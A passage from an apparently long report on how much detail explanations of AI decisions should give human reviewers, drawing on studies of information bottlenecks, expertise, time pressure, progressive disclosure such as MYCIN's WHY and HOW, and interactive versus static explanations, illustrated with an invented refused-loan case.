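The worked example takes the summary and the full report as given. A designer also has to decide what goes into the summary. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, treats this as a trade-off between how useful a summary is and how much detail it keeps. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, apply it to explanations. The method looks for the summary that maximises:

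I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

*X* is the full detail, *Z* is the summary the reader sees, and *Y* is whatever the reader needs to predict. *I* stands for mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing from knowing another, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *I(Y;Z)* measures how informative the summary is about *Y*, and *I(X;Z)* measures its complexity, or how much of the original detail it keeps. *β* sets how heavily each bit of complexity counts against a summary, so a higher *β* favours a simpler one.

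For the loan, suppose that half of all applicants have high debts and, independently, half of all register extracts are out of date. Suppose also that a decision needs checking if and only if its extract is out of date, and that *β* is 0.3.

| What the summary includes | Informativeness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt level and age of extract | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Age of extract | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
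| Debt level | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The best summary gives only the age of the extract, because debt level takes just as much effort to read and doesn't help with this question. If *β* rose above 1, it would be better to show nothing.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to anything people experience. In one experiment, with 51 participants, an AI agent had to cross a five-by-five grid in which each square carried a reward between −1 and +1. The explanation was a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them without regard to reward, such as by column, so that the researchers could make a map less accurate without making it simpler. They measured inaccuracy as distortion, the average squared error in predicting a square's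 reward from the map.

Participants then ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the best route they could, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. They understood less when distortion was higher. On a grid with random rewards, distortion correlated with the quality of their rankings at −0.83 and of their routes at −0.68. More complex maps came with a higher workload (a correlation of 0.53). On a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, that correlation was only 0.23, which could be chance, but the link was clear when the researchers analysed both grids together.

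A second experiment, in which 47 people learned how much different colours were worth, gave weaker results. Distortion correlated with the rankings at only −0.40 and −0.47, and had no significant relationship with the routes. Lucky guesses may partly explain the weaker results. Sanneman and colleagues also note that the explanation was separate from the grid where participants drew their routes, so participants had to translate from one to the other. The written directions in the maze experiments had the same drawback.

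The formula explains why reviewers need different amounts of detail. *β* is higher for a busy officer than for an unhurried one, and a system that adapts detail to its reader would in effect be estimating it. But the designer has to choose *Y* in advance, and a reviewer is often looking for a problem that nobody anticipated. If *Y* is the AI's score, the best summary will leave out the date of the extract, because the date doesn't affect the score. That summary might explain the model very well and still be useless for catching the error. The participants in the experiments weren't looking for errors, so the results support the link between complexity and workload better than any particular length of explanation for reviewers.

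### Value to an ideal reader and to a real one

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from the decision instead. They define the most that an explanation could possibly add as:

R_X − R_∅

*R_X* is the average payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees all the features *X* of each case. *R_∅* is the average payoff of an equally rational decision-maker who knows only how common each outcome is and so treats every case alike. If the difference is small, telling cases apart gains little, so no explanation will help much.

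Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one and 0.5 for no biopsy. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate the possible gain at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff from deciding without any information about the patient.

They also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation itself. A program computes the explanation from the features of the case and the AI's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who has both already knows everything in it. An explanation can only help people who don't fully use the information they have, and how much it helps depends on what they miss.

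The proof assumes that the reader has all of the AI's inputs. An officer who can't see when the bank obtained the register extract would learn this from an explanation that gave the date, so even an ideal officer could benefit. This is another reason to put the source of a figure in the summary.

For real readers, Guo and colleagues add two measures. One is R_X − R_H, where *R_H* is the best payoff anyone could get from knowing only the decision a person made without the explanation. This difference measures how much useful information those decisions left unused. The other is the behavioural value, B − B₀, where *B* is people's average payoff with the explanation and *B₀* is their average payoff without it. An experimenter can estimate this by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants. The behavioural value doesn't include reading time, so a bank would still have to subtract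 c × t.

Guo and colleagues used these measures to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little that their own decisions didn't already reflect, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. Before designing any explanation, a bank could use the same approach and ask its officers to decide some past cases without one to see what they miss.

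In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for highlighting the words that influenced the AI's decision. Random highlights give no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps closer reading.

A further test varied the amount of detail, with a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of a human. Qwen judged whether a text classifier had trained on toxic comments, using explanations that listed one to five of the classifier's most important internal features. An ideal reader would have gained almost nothing from the fourth and fifth features, but Qwen's accuracy kept rising, by 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. The information bottleneck would cut this redundant detail, but a reader who makes imperfect use of the first three features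 may still benefit from two more. Researchers would have to repeat the test with people to find out whether they benefit too.

Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation doesn't have to let people verify the AI's answer. A general warning that the AI is unreliable might be more useful than reasons for a specific answer, if it prompts people to use knowledge that the AI lacks. This is a fair qualification to the case for checkable evidence. An officer who reads that the system often gets recently repaid debts wrong can't verify the refusal from that warning, but would know to check the bank statement.

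### Experience

In the formula for the value of reading, experience mainly changes *d*, the chance of catching an error. Suppose an experienced officer catches 55% of errors from the summary and 60% from the full report, because anything odd in the summary stands out. For that officer, the extra seven minutes are worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 35% of the time. For a new officer who catches 10% from the summary and 50% from the full report, reading everything is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 4.4%, which includes ordinary cases. But if the new officer doesn't know enough to use the report, and catches only 12% of errors with it, reading it is almost never worth the time. Whether beginners need more detail therefore depends on how well they can use it, which the formula can't determine.

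Research on teaching suggests that the right amount of detail depends on how much the reviewer already knows. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) describes how techniques that work very well for inexperienced learners can stop helping more experienced ones, or even hold them back. Guidance makes up for what beginners don't know, but people who already know the material have to spend effort processing guidance they don't need.

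*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment that compared worked examples with practice problems in coordinate geometry. Weaker students did better on a later test after studying worked examples, but for stronger students it made no significant difference. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, in which the effect did reverse. On average, learners with little prior knowledge did better with a lot of support, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge did better with little support, by about 0.4.

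This is solid evidence about learning, but applying it to reviewers takes some guesswork. The studies measured what people learned, not whether they caught a wrong decision, and a worked example adds structure as well as detail. "Expertise" here also means knowledge of a specific task, not high-level professional skill, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A loan officer with twenty years' experience might be a beginner at reading feature attributions.

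Workers' stated preferences fit the same pattern. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what people need from AI at work, experts wanted brief signals to quickly support or challenge their own judgment, and detailed explanations could get in their way. Brief output could give trainees too little information. Stated preferences are limited evidence, though, because people's ratings of explanations have been a poor guide to how well they use them.

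In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured decisions instead. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment platform to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. After a short training module on effective praise, all participants saw verdicts from GPT-4, which were right in 16 of every 20 cases. The verdicts appeared alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both reasoning and highlights.

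| Shown with the verdict | Over-reliance: tutors | Over-reliance: others | Under-reliance: tutors | Under-reliance: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Tutors accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than non-tutors did, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Because the AI was usually right, non-tutors were more accurate, at 74% to 77% compared with 70% to 73% for tutors. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, by accepting every AI verdict.

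Across the two groups, written reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither improved accuracy significantly. People spent six or seven seconds per case with only the verdict, and between 10 and 13 seconds with any explanation. If tutors had needed less detail than the others, the explanations should have helped the others more, but there is no clear sign that they did.

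However, the study is a weak test of expertise. Without AI, tutors judged 69.6% of cases correctly and the others 71.4%, so the tutors had no measurable advantage. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 rather than 39. Their greater scepticism could come from confidence in their training, their age or how the researchers recruited them. Each over-reliance figure is also based on only four AI mistakes per person. The experiment does show that professional training can make people more willing to overrule an AI without making them better at knowing when to do so.

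### Enjoyment of thinking

Some people like thinking hard more than others do. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a short questionnaire that includes statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." People who score high might get more out of a long explanation, since the effort bothers them less.

Cau and Spano tested this in their loan experiment by splitting participants at the median score. When explanations were available, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how hard they found the task (p = 0.47). The accuracy estimate rules out a large difference. If low scorers got 60% of decisions right, the result would be compatible with high scorers getting about 56% to 65% right. Both groups also said the details of the application mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation, and then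 the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

Earlier findings are mixed. Cau and Spano cite a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made people think before accepting AI advice worked better for high scorers. In a 2019 study of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues, explanations made low scorers more confident and high scorers less confident. A follow-up a year later found no such effect. One difference is that the follow-up always displayed the explanations, while users in the 2019 study had to open them.

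So need for cognition might matter mainly when people have to make an effort to get an explanation, which would be a concern for any design that hides detail until someone asks for it. But Cau and Spano had also tested on-demand explanations for job applications, and found no difference there either. The maze experiments are also inconclusive. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign in the largest mazes that the benefit of highlighted routes depended on need for cognition. In the medium mazes, an unplanned analysis found that the highlights made less difference to people who scored high on the trait. On this evidence, a bank would have little reason to give its officers a personality test before deciding how much detail to show them.

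### Time pressure

A long queue makes each minute of an officer's time more expensive. In the worked example, the full report was worth reading when the AI's chance of being wrong was above 8.75%. If a minute costs €12 instead of €5, that threshold rises to 21%, and the full report is no longer worth reading even in doubtful cases. By this calculation, an officer who skims when busy may be making the right choice for the bank, even though they will miss more errors.

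There is some evidence that people rely on AI more under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measured how far 28 participants shifted towards the AI's estimates. Their average weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely, rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Participants who were more confident in their own ability beforehand relied on the AI slightly less, though that result is borderline. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

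The shift under time pressure is small, and moving towards the AI's estimate is a mistake only when that estimate is worse than one's own. The comparison is also between hurried and unhurried people, not short and long explanations, so it doesn't establish that hurried reviewers need shorter explanations. Chen and colleagues suspect that overloaded teachers might follow the AI without reading its explanations carefully. If so, the length of the explanation would matter less than whether the AI's verdict came with a warning.

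## How does an explanation that opens on demand work?

The right amount of detail depends on the officer and the case, so a bank can't fix it in advance. Progressive disclosure leaves part of the choice to the reader by showing a short first layer and revealing more only when the reader asks. The designer still decides what the first layer contains and what each request opens. The idea is about fifty years old, and one early system had an advantage that most current ones lack.

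### WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. The program applied if-then rules from medical experts. It asked the physician about the patient and worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, to the facts it needed.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history of this work, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question as LISP code. The team realised that an English translation of the rule would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another, HOW.

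*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of a 1977 article by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category, and listed three facts it had already established, including the organism's shape. It then gave the rule that if the infection was not caught in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria.

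When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level and explained that the category would help to identify the organism. Typing HOW moved down a level. When asked how it had concluded that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN named the rule it had used and the weight of the evidence. When asked for the source of a laboratory stain result, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered.

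MYCIN could give more detail on demand because it kept a record of each goal, the rules it tried, and the reason any rule failed. Every layer of an explanation came from the steps the program had taken, so nobody had to write separate short and long versions. A neural network leaves no such record in readable form, so a designer has to construct the layers, and a deeper layer may be only a longer approximation of what the network did.

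"You said so" may be the most useful of these replies for a reviewer, because it ends the chain of explanations at something a person can check. For the refused loan, a reviewer would similarly trace the 19-point deduction to the debt figure, and the debt figure to the January extract. Scott and colleagues also wanted an explanation system to explain why it had *not* used a piece of information. A loan officer who asked why the system had not used the bank statement would be close to finding the error.

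The commands had limits. Rules often left out the medical reason for their conclusions, which made them a poor teaching tool. MYCIN also couldn't use earlier exchanges to interpret a new question, and the team found that some simple questions could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. In 1980, Jerry Wallis began a prototype that rated rules and concepts for complexity and used the ratings to fit explanations to the user's expertise.

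### Training wheels

Hiding detail has a separate history in ordinary software. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) traces it to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to early word processors, whose designers hid advanced controls from people who were still learning.

The classic example is the "training wheels" word processor of 1984. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers took a commercial word processor and disabled functions that beginners rarely needed but that could get them into trouble. People learned more efficiently with this version in two experiments, one on learning by doing and the other on learning from a manual.

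This is good evidence for hiding controls, but it doesn't apply as well to explanations. Disabling a button keeps a beginner from pressing it by mistake, but a loan officer may miss an error if the date that would reveal it isn't on the screen.

### The emotion meter

Springer and Whittaker applied the idea to explanations of AI with the E-meter, a web page that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was as they typed. Its model had a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and combined the weights of those that appeared in the text. Its ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were off by about 16 points on average. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each listed word to show how it had affected the rating.

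In the first study, 74 people watched animations of both versions before using either. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average and the gauge alone 4.24. Many liked being able to see how it worked, and one participant said this made it seem more reliable. Each person then used both versions to write about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the gauge alone, and they trusted the two versions about equally.

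Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the two versions. The colours also exposed mistakes. One participant couldn't get past the E-meter marking "isolated" as unimportant, because their most negative thought centred on that word. Seeing less detail led some people to imagine a better system. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge alone believed that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which looked only at single words.

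Springer and Whittaker conclude that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors, because it lets them form a rough idea of how the system works. That may be sensible for a mood diary, but a reviewer needs almost the opposite, because a reviewer's job is to find those errors.

### Pressing the button twice

The second study had twelve students think aloud while they used the E-meter. Six saw coloured words as they typed. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished writing. They then got a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?", which revealed the colours.

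Springer's doctoral thesis, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), gives more detail about one student who had called the gauge inaccurate and said they had no way to interpret it. After pressing the button, the student could see why the rating was wrong, because they worked out that the system went word by word and had probably counted "my best friend" as positive in a passage about the friend's arrest.

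The button left another student more confused. They had assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words, but the colours didn't fit. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," they said. Four of the twelve students saw a mismatch of this kind. The words had different weights, so one strongly negative word could cancel out several mildly positive ones. The second layer displayed the words but didn't make their weights clear enough to explain the mismatch.

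A third student pointed at the button again and asked whether it would show anything else. It would not, and the student said, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does."

Springer and Whittaker took this as a model for a better design, which they proposed but did not test. The E-meter would first show only the rating. One press would add a note that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words. The next would show the few words that mattered most, and another would show the rest. Further presses could describe where the training data came from or how the model works.

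### Surprise makes people look

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2020), a follow-up with four studies, found that people were more likely to consult an explanation, and learned more from it, while they were still figuring out how the system worked.

Springer's thesis reports an experiment that appears to be one of the four. In it, 53 people used the E-meter twice. The coloured words appeared at three fixed points in each writing task and stayed until the participant dismissed them. People looked longest the first time, which was also when most of them said their understanding had improved. They looked about 7% longer for each step by which the gauge differed from their own view of their writing, or up to 23% longer for the largest difference. Because the colours appeared automatically, the experiment measured how long people looked at an explanation, not whether they would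 have opened it.

Springer's interviews with 17 university advisors are closer to real review. The advisors tried a system that rated each student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. A "View Detail" link opened a list of the factors for and against. Advisors were eager to see the explanation when a rating surprised them, but the interviewer often had to prompt them to look when they agreed with it.

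One advisor agreed that a student's risk was moderate, then saw in the explanation that the system had the student's average first-term grade as 3.3. The advisor thought it might really be 1.8. As with the refused loan, the verdict looked plausible and the possible error was in the data. An advisor who opened explanations only after a surprising verdict would have missed it.

The advisors were seeing the feature for the first time in these interviews, and Springer doesn't count how often each reaction occurred. Still, the interviews suggest that designers shouldn't rely on reviewers' curiosity to uncover an error in a verdict that looks right.

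### Levels, questions and increments

Springer and Whittaker propose nested levels, in which each request opens a more detailed version of the same explanation. In *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023) built basic, intermediate and advanced levels of explanation for a system that recommends scientific papers. They drew on two principles from earlier research, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system did.

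A first layer can't be complete, but it should be sound. In the loan example, it should also be accurate about the world. The statement "A register extract from January lists debts of €13,000" is true and only a few words longer than "The applicant has debts of €13,000", which is false.

Nested levels open in a fixed order, so an officer who wants to know where the debt figure came from may first have to open two layers about the model. A menu of questions lets the reader go straight to the answer. The best-known source for such menus is the question bank by Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), whose questions include why the system gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if an input were different, and how to change the result. Each question needs a different kind of explanation. A feature attribution answers "why", a counterfactual answers "how to change the result", and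 a tool that recalculates the score answers "what if".

The two designs can work together. For *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) wrote 36 questions and answers about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. They sorted the questions into four categories: data, system details, usage and context. Within each category, topics had three levels. One topic went from the features the system used, to their exact weights, to how it calculated those weights. The researchers printed each answer on a separate sheet, gave participants the base level and an overview of all the questions, and let them ask for any other sheet.

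Explanations can also grow in increments. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) illustrates this with a system that predicts house prices. A single rule for all houses is easy to remember but often inaccurate, and it is impossible to remember a separate, accurate explanation for each house. The method finds a simple formula for typical houses and adds corrections for unusual ones. In the paper's example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a typical house. For a larger house, the correction adds another $51,000 per bathroom, so each one adds $68,000.

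The reader keeps the first rule and learns only what changes. If a formula uses four features, separate formulas for typical and unusual houses require the reader to learn eight numbers. With increments, the reader learns the first four numbers plus any corrections, and the method sets as many corrections as it can to zero. If only two features need corrections, the reader learns six numbers.

This suits a loan officer who sees the same model every day. Suppose the bank's model deducted two points per €1,000 of excess debt for most applicants but three for the self-employed. The officer could learn the two-point rule once, and the explanation would mention the extra point only for self-employed applicants. The explanation would not help with the stale car loan, where the model worked correctly.

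### Deciding what goes where

Small studies give some idea of how hard it is to sort content into layers. In the think-aloud sessions, one student wanted only the "big emotionally heavy words", while another needed the relative weights to understand the gauge. A layer with only the strongest words would have suited the first student, but the second would have needed one that showed the weights.

The advisors understood a grade average immediately but not "average outcome in major", a figure the system's makers had calculated from the records of many students. They asked for definitions of only some factors, and for some they also wanted to know the cutoff between positive and negative. A single "factors" level would therefore give too much detail on some items and too little on others. Letting readers expand each item separately would probably work better.

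Schmude and colleagues gave 43 participants, working alone or in groups, four tasks about a fictional job-seeker called Harald. The answers were spread across different categories and levels of the explanation. Participants could place Harald in the right band of job prospects by estimating from the rough weights on the base level or by finding the exact weights and calculating. To find out whether he could correct his data or appeal, they had to locate the right sheet. The information a reader needs doesn't always fit the designer's division into basic and advanced. People working alone read the explanations in more depth than the groups and did better on the tasks. But the final decision was whether the agency should use the algorithm at all, which differs from checking its result for Harald.

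Guesmi and colleagues considered the right amount of detail subjective, so they interviewed 14 students and researchers about what each level should contain. They report that control over the level could improve trust and satisfaction. This finding is encouraging for the design but gives little evidence of whether people would catch more errors.

A designer also has to consider what each piece leads readers to assume. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects a likely misreading of the other. In their example of predicting heart attack risk, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so a patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise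 would change the prediction, but on its own it might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters.

Xuan and colleagues argue that a good pair overlaps enough for the reader to connect its parts, but not so much that the second repeats the first. They haven't yet tested this with users. How much a pair adds also depends on the model. For the loan, an officer could work out the counterfactual from the attribution. The applicant is 9 points short and each €1,000 of debt subtracts 2 points, so the debts would have to be €4,500 lower, at €8,500. The counterfactual saves some arithmetic but adds little new information. It could add much more for a model whose inputs interact.

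### An expandable explanation for the refused loan

In an invented design for the refused loan, the officer would see this first:

> The recommendation is to refuse the application, which scored 41 against a pass mark of 50. The main reason is the applicant's debts of €13,000, including a €9,000 car loan, listed in a register extract dated January. The applicant's good income counts in their favour. The recommendation does not use the bank statement on file, which is newer than the extract. Past audits found errors in 12% of refusals with scores from 40 to 49.

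Below it are five questions, each with two levels:

| Question | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the score 41? | 58 − 19 − 6 + 8 = 41, with "January extract" beside the 19 | The rule for debts: two points off for every €1,000 above €3,500 |
| Why not approve? | Income adds 8 points, but debts and time in the job take off 25 | Similar applicants whom the bank approved, and whether they repaid |
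| What would change the result? | Debts of €8,500 or less | Combinations, such as debts of €11,500 and no deduction for time in the job |
| What if a figure is wrong? | A box for a corrected figure, which recalculates the score | The contributions to the new score |
| Where do the figures come from? | Each input with its source and date, largest effect first | The register extract and the bank statement, side by side |

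An officer who notices the January date can open the last question, compare the two documents and find the final payment on the car loan. The officer can then enter debts of €4,000 under "What if a figure is wrong?" and get a score of 59. The officer needs only two of the five questions and doesn't have to see the other fifty or so lines of the full report.

Other routes are less direct. An officer who asks why the score is 41 gets a correct sum, which would be reassuring if it left out the date of the debt figure. Every layer that uses the debt figure therefore has to show its date. An officer who suspects the deduction for time in the job can learn from the third question that removing it would raise the score only to 47. Job history alone therefore can't have determined the decision, and the debts are the better thing to check.

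An officer who wants to approve an applicant could keep entering figures in the recalculation box until one passed. To guard against this, the bank could ask for a document to support any correction before the new score counts.

### What belongs in the first layer

One way to choose what goes in the first layer is to consider which facts a reader would know to ask for. The advisors knew that they didn't understand "average outcome in major", so they asked. Definitions, weights and the model's rules can therefore be left out until the reader asks for them. An officer who sees an ordinary debt figure has no particular reason to ask how old it is, so its date belongs in the first layer.

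The same applies to missing data. One advisor was alarmed by a student who was entering a fifth year without a declared major, but the system rated the student as only a moderate risk. The advisor knew that the university's deadlines mattered and could tell that the system had ignored them. A newer colleague might have assumed that sixty variables covered everything, and would benefit most from being told what the system left out. The line should name only the omissions that bear on this case, such as the unread bank statement, because a full list would be endless.

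The explanation should show uncertainty before the officer opens anything, because it helps the officer decide whether to read further. In the earlier calculation, the full report became worth reading at an error rate of 8.75%, so a rate of 12% is a reason to continue. The rate comes from past audits rather than the model's stated confidence, which can be misleading.

A one-line reason against the decision makes the case look less settled. Without it, the first layer would give only reasons for refusal and could satisfy the officer too soon, as the explanations of wrong answers did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The line may not lead the officer to the right problem, though. Here, the applicant's good income is a reason to approve, but it has nothing to do with the car loan.

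Every line in the first layer takes time to read on every application. Narayanan and colleagues found that an extra line of explanation took about four seconds to use. At €5 a minute, that costs about 33 cents. If catching a wrong decision saves €2,000, a line pays for itself by exposing one more error in every 6,000 cases. This calculation would justify almost any line, and a bank can end up with sixty, because it ignores how each added line draws attention from the others. Reviewers will also soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every file.

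The bank could therefore show the warning about the bank statement only when outdated items could change the verdict. The €9,000 car loan lowers the applicant's score by 18 points, twice what they need to pass, so the warning appears. A €2,000 card balance from January would lower it by only 4 points. Removing that balance would leave the score at 45, which still fails, so the officer would see no warning. The system would have to check the combined effect of all the outdated items, since three such balances together would change the verdict.

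## Do interactive explanations beat static ones with the same content?

The expandable explanation of the refused loan looks useful, but few researchers have run experiments to test whether this kind of explanation works better than a static report with the same content. More have tested interactive explanations in general, meaning any explanation whose content or order the reader controls by expanding it, stepping through it, changing the inputs or questioning a chatbot.

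### Early comparisons

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a clear benefit from interactivity. They showed 199 online participants an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. In the interactive versions, participants could change any of an applicant's fifteen attributes, such as test scores, and see whether the decision changed. In the static versions, they scrolled through a fixed set of applicants. A quiz then tested whether they knew which attributes mattered and could predict the algorithm's decisions. The interactive versions improved both quiz results and how well participants felt they understood the algorithm, but took longer to use. Trust in the algorithm stayed about the same.

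Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured people's decisions in three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions an online biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, which received different combinations of static, interactive or no help during training and afterwards. In the two tasks about defendants, the interactive explanations let people change details such as age or prior arrests and see whether the AI's prediction changed.

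Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over static ones in any of the three tasks, or reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the two tasks about defendants, however, more people called the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive. Participants with interactive explanations spent about 12 minutes on the study, and the others spent 7.

The controls may even have drawn attention to the wrong features. People who had used an interactive explanation were more likely to say that age and type of offence had most influenced their own predictions about pretrial release, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome. In pilot interviews, people either ignored the controls or played with them at length, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

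*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested four versions of an explanation in an insurance scenario with 80 people. Interactivity made people more satisfied but did not improve their objective understanding, according to a summary in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026).

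A larger study found little benefit from interactivity. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, trained 360 people to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, using five examples. Half could change a mushroom's features and see how the AI's feature attributions and predicted probability changed. The rest saw a fixed plot. Everyone was then shown 20 new mushrooms without explanations and, for each one, either decided themselves or handed the decision to the AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations, their trust after training or how often they handed over a decision.

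The paper reports fewer wrong decisions among people who had used the adjustable version, but without a clear statistical test, and it found no significant difference in right decisions. Every mushroom ended in a right decision, a wrong decision or a handover. If right decisions were equally common in both groups, the group with fewer wrong decisions must have had more handovers, and that difference in handovers could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

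### When the interactive version contains more information

In many of these comparisons, the interactive version gave people access to more information. One of the static versions that Cheng and colleagues tested showed 20 randomly chosen applicants. Two of them might differ in ten attributes, so a reader couldn't tell which attribute had changed the decision. Someone with the interactive version could raise only one test score and see whether the decision changed. The better quiz results might therefore come from having control or from seeing more informative comparisons.

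Liu and colleagues' static explanation coloured each feature to show whether it pushed the prediction up or down, but did not show the size of its weight. The interactive one listed the weights, so if it had improved people's decisions, it would have been unclear whether the controls or the weights were responsible.

To separate these effects, an experimenter needs informational parity, meaning that the static and interactive versions make the same information available. Suppose officers who can recalculate the score catch more errors than officers who see only the original score. The bank might get the same benefit by adding a line to the static report, such as "Without the €9,000 car loan, the score would be 59." Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 loan study by Bove and colleagues in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood the system better than people who had only one.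 So extra facts may be enough to produce a benefit.

When a model has many inputs, a static explanation can't show the result of every possible change, so an interactive tool may be the only practical way to provide that information. The extra information is then a real advantage of interactivity. A bank choosing between two finished products could reasonably compare them as they are. The two need to have the same content only when the goal is to find out what the interactive control itself contributes.

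Time also complicates the comparison. People with interactive explanations spent longer in both Cheng's experiment and Liu's, so anything more they learned may be due to the extra time.

### Control over counterfactuals

Kölmel and colleagues designed their experiment so that the interactive and static explanations contained the same information. They recruited 64 students with technical or engineering majors to a laboratory in Karlsruhe and gave them 30 minutes to work out how a classifier behaved. The data had six features, labelled only A to F so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A, B and C affected F, the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but did not affect F.

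Participants chose from ten cases and pressed a button to get ten counterfactuals for the chosen case, each showing changes that would flip the prediction. The software looked for versions of the case that flipped the prediction with as little change as possible. It measured the total change as:

Σ wᵢ × |new valueᵢ − original valueᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here, *wᵢ* is the weight on feature *i*, and dividing by the range puts all features on the same scale. A runs from 0 to 100 and C from 0 to 50. With both weights at 1, changing A by 20 counts as 0.2 and changing C by 20 counts as 0.4. If either change would flip the prediction, the software selects the change to A. If A's weight rises to 3, the change to A counts as 0.6, and the software selects the change to C instead.

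One group set these weights with sliders and could exclude features. For another group, the system chose the settings at random each time, and for the third, it always kept the weights equal. Everyone could ask for as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked.

| Average | Fixed weights | Random weights | User-controlled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (quiz, out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
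| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

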